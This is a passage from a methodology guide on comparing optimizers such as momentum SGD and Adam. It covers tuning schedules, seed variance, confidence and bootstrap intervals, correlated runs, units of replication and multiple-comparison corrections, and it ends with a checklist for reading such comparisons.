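| Cosine, warmup | 54.67 | 54.67 | 54.67 | 56.83 | 45.48 |
| Linear (default) | 54.67 | 52.00 | 52.00 | 57.69 | 46.82 |
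| Linear, warmup | 54.67 | 54.67 | 53.33 | 57.14 | 45.00 |
| Multi-step | 52.00 | 53.33 | 52.00 | 47.82 | 44.29 |
| Multi-step, warmup | 50.67 | 53.33 | 52.00 | 51.35 | 44.04 |

On Amazon-WILDS, momentum SGD leads under the default schedule, but all three optimizers score 54.67 when each uses its best schedule. Across the eight schedules, momentum SGD beats Adam in two, trails it in two and ties it in four, so this dataset should not count as a win for non-adaptive optimizers.

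The gap on CivilComments is more robust. Momentum SGD leads Adam by 10.9 points when each uses its best schedule and by 11.6 when both use cosine decay, but by only about 3.5 with a constant learning rate. Most of the gap appears only with decay, which adds almost ten points to momentum SGD's score and at most 2.5 to Adam's. It is unclear from the experiment why Adam benefits so little. If Adam's learning rates were too high throughout, as they may have been given how they were sampled, a better search could close part of the gap.

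### Using a large ε as a control

With a large enough ε and a learning rate raised to match, Adam behaves like momentum SGD, so it should reach the same score. If it doesn't, the experimenter should look for a fault in the code or the search before blaming adaptivity. When Naganuma and colleagues raised ε, Adam's OOD accuracy moved towards momentum SGD's, which makes a fault in the code less likely. This result can't show that Adam was well tuned at small ε, because the search had already found good settings for momentum SGD, and Adam behaves like it at large ε.

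### How much do results vary between seeds?

A random seed is a number that fixes chance events in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Running the same setting with new seeds shows how much the score varies when nothing else changes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that, in its experiments, the variation between training runs was about twice as large as the error bar researchers usually quote.

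Naganuma and colleagues ran three seeds on PACS.

| Seed | Momentum SGD | Adam | Momentum SGD's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 86.47% | 81.20% | 5.27 |
| 2022 | 86.47% | 87.06% | −0.59 |
| 2023 | 87.74% | 85.69% | 2.05 |

A comparison using only the first seed would show a large lead for momentum SGD, and one using only the second would put Adam ahead. The average lead is 2.24 points. A 95% confidence interval for it is

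mean ± t · s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the n differences. With three seeds, t is 4.303, as *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) notes in its own three-seed comparison. The interval runs from −5.0 to +9.5 points, so these seeds alone can't settle which optimizer is better on PACS. They don't even establish that Adam varies more. Its variance was about 17 times momentum SGD's, but with three normally distributed results each, a ratio at least that far from 1 would occur about 11% of the time by chance.

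To plan the number of seeds, suppose that both methods have standard deviation σ between seeds and that the true difference is Δ. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each method needs about

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ²/Δ²

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, reports a σ of about 5 points. At that σ, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, and a gain of 2 points takes about 99. With the variances observed on PACS, detecting a gap of 3.1 points would take about 9 seeds per optimizer, and a gap of 1 point would take about 78. According to the guide, σ must measure the spread between independent training runs, not between test questions or between steps of one run.

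Evaluating one model repeatedly also underestimates the uncertainty. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports that retraining the same image generator with 25 different seeds changed FID 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from a fixed model. Drawing new images changed it by about 0.4%, so retraining would change it by roughly 1.3%. If the same percentage applied to Qing and Li's tuned models, Muon-C's lead of 0.12 over Muon would be a little under two standard deviations when comparing one run of each.

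Three seeds are sometimes enough to establish a ranking. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) trained a language model of 125 million parameters with AdamW and with SF-NorMuon, a relative of Muon that needs no learning-rate schedule. The loss averaged 3.350 with AdamW and 3.318 with SF-NorMuon, and SF-NorMuon led by 0.028 to 0.036 on every seed. The 95% interval for the lead is 0.022 to 0.042. But the paper repeated seeds only at this small size, because runs of its 772-million-parameter model took too much compute. The interval is therefore weak evidence of how much results vary in the larger model.

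### Bootstrap intervals from a few runs

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly sampling the observed runs with replacement. The experimenter averages each sample and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends the bootstrap because it is often more robust than the t interval, especially for results combined across tasks. With very few runs, though, the bootstrap makes results look too certain.

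On Amazon-WILDS, Nesterov momentum beat Adam by 1.33, 0.40 and 1.34 points across three seeds. A bootstrap resample draws three of these differences with replacement, so the chance that all three draws are the smallest difference is 1 in 27, or 3.7%, and the same holds for the largest. The 95% bootstrap interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so it runs from the smallest difference to the largest, 0.40 to 1.34. The t interval runs from −0.3 to 2.4 and includes zero. If two methods were equally good, all three differences would have the same sign a quarter of the time, and the bootstrap interval would wrongly exclude zero each time.

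*Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) computes bootstrap intervals over four seeds, treats the intervals as descriptions of those runs only, and reports the individual results. It also notes that the intervals leave out the uncertainty from having just 31 test photographs.

### Varying more than the seed

Most papers tune once, then rerun the best setting with new initial weights. Bouthillier and colleagues show that this makes results look more precise than they are. They trained models on five tasks, including image classification, sentiment classification and predicting how protein fragments bind. The choice of training and test examples caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the data.

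If k runs share one tuned setting, their results are correlated. With variance V for each run and average correlation ρ, the variance of their mean is

V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k

The first term shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches ρV. With ρ = 0.1, even 100 runs are only about as informative as nine independent ones. In the experiments, varying only the initial weights was never better than about two independent repetitions of tuning and training, no matter how many runs were added. Varying everything except the tuning was much better, equivalent to between 2 and 100 independent repetitions depending on the task. A hundred of these runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when retuning every time. An experimenter who lacks the compute to repeat the search should therefore vary the data split, data order and initial weights together.

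Giving both methods the same splits and seeds makes the comparison more precise, because chance effects that help or harm both methods cancel in the difference. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend about 29 such pairs. They count how often method A beats method B and bootstrap the pairs to get an interval for that proportion. They conclude that A is better if the interval's lower end is above 50% and its upper end is above 75%. In simulations, this rule missed about 30% of meaningful differences, while comparing single runs missed about 75%. A can pass by winning 20 of 29 pairs, or 69%, so passing doesn't show that A wins three times out of four.

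### What counts as one observation

A study with thousands of models can still have very few independent observations relevant to its claim. The right unit of replication depends on the claim, as the comparison of momentum SGD and Adam shows.

| Claim | One observation | Number available |
|---|---|---|
| One setting of momentum SGD beats one setting of Adam on PACS | A training run with a new seed | 3 per optimizer |
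| Tuned momentum SGD beats tuned Adam on PACS | A complete search | 1 per optimizer, plus the check with a different start |
| Momentum SGD beats Adam on shifted data in general | A dataset | 10 |

The table leaves out the count of 612 trials on PACS because the trials are parts of two searches, not separate observations. Checkpoints from one run aren't separate observations either, and *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats them as repeated measurements of that run. Runs used to develop a method also need to stay separate from those used to confirm it. *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry* (2026) never pools its development and confirmation seeds.

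Zaveri applied the same principle to the frozen selection rule, averaging over the seeds and treating the 14 test domains as the observations. If the two selection rules were equally good, each domain's difference could as easily have had the opposite sign, so Zaveri recalculated the average difference for all 16,384 combinations of signs. The p-value was 0.837, which means chance could easily have produced the observed gain.

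More seeds can't make up for too few datasets. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates the variation due to training seeds, test environments and repeated evaluation. To see why this helps, suppose a difference between optimizers has a variance of 9 across seeds and 16 across datasets. With 5 seeds and 4 datasets, the standard error of the average is √(9/5 + 16/4), or 2.4 points. With 50 seeds it is still 2.0.

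### Correcting for many comparisons

The more comparisons a study makes, the more likely it is that at least one looks significant by chance. If momentum SGD and Adam were equally good and were compared in a separate test on each of 12 independent tasks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 46%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to about 0.4%. Holm's method, which Zaveri used for secondary tests, applies that threshold to the smallest p-value and progressively looser ones to the rest. For many related tests, the textbook also suggests controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported differences that are false.

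Comparing the best member of each group creates a further problem because it favors the larger group. On nine of their 12 tasks, Naganuma and colleagues tested three non-adaptive optimizers and two adaptive ones. If all five were equally good, a non-adaptive optimizer would score highest 60% of the time. The non-adaptive group would then have a 5.9% chance of winning at least 10 of the 12 tasks, compared with 1.9% if each group had one member. The 10 wins reported under oracle selection are therefore weaker evidence than they look.

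### A checklist for reading a comparison

- Are the search ranges, sampling scales and trial counts given for every method, and do the best values lie away from the edges?
- Had the best validation scores levelled off, and does the ranking stay the same if both searches stop at the same number of trials?
- Does the baseline match published results when both are averages chosen by the same selection rule?
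- Did each method have its own learning-rate schedule and enough training steps?
- Are there several independent runs per method, with the individual scores shown?
- Do the error bars reflect new training runs, or only repeated testing of one model?
- If the claim is about methods in general, how many independent datasets support it?
- How many methods, datasets and measures did the researchers compare, and did they choose the main comparison before seeing the results?
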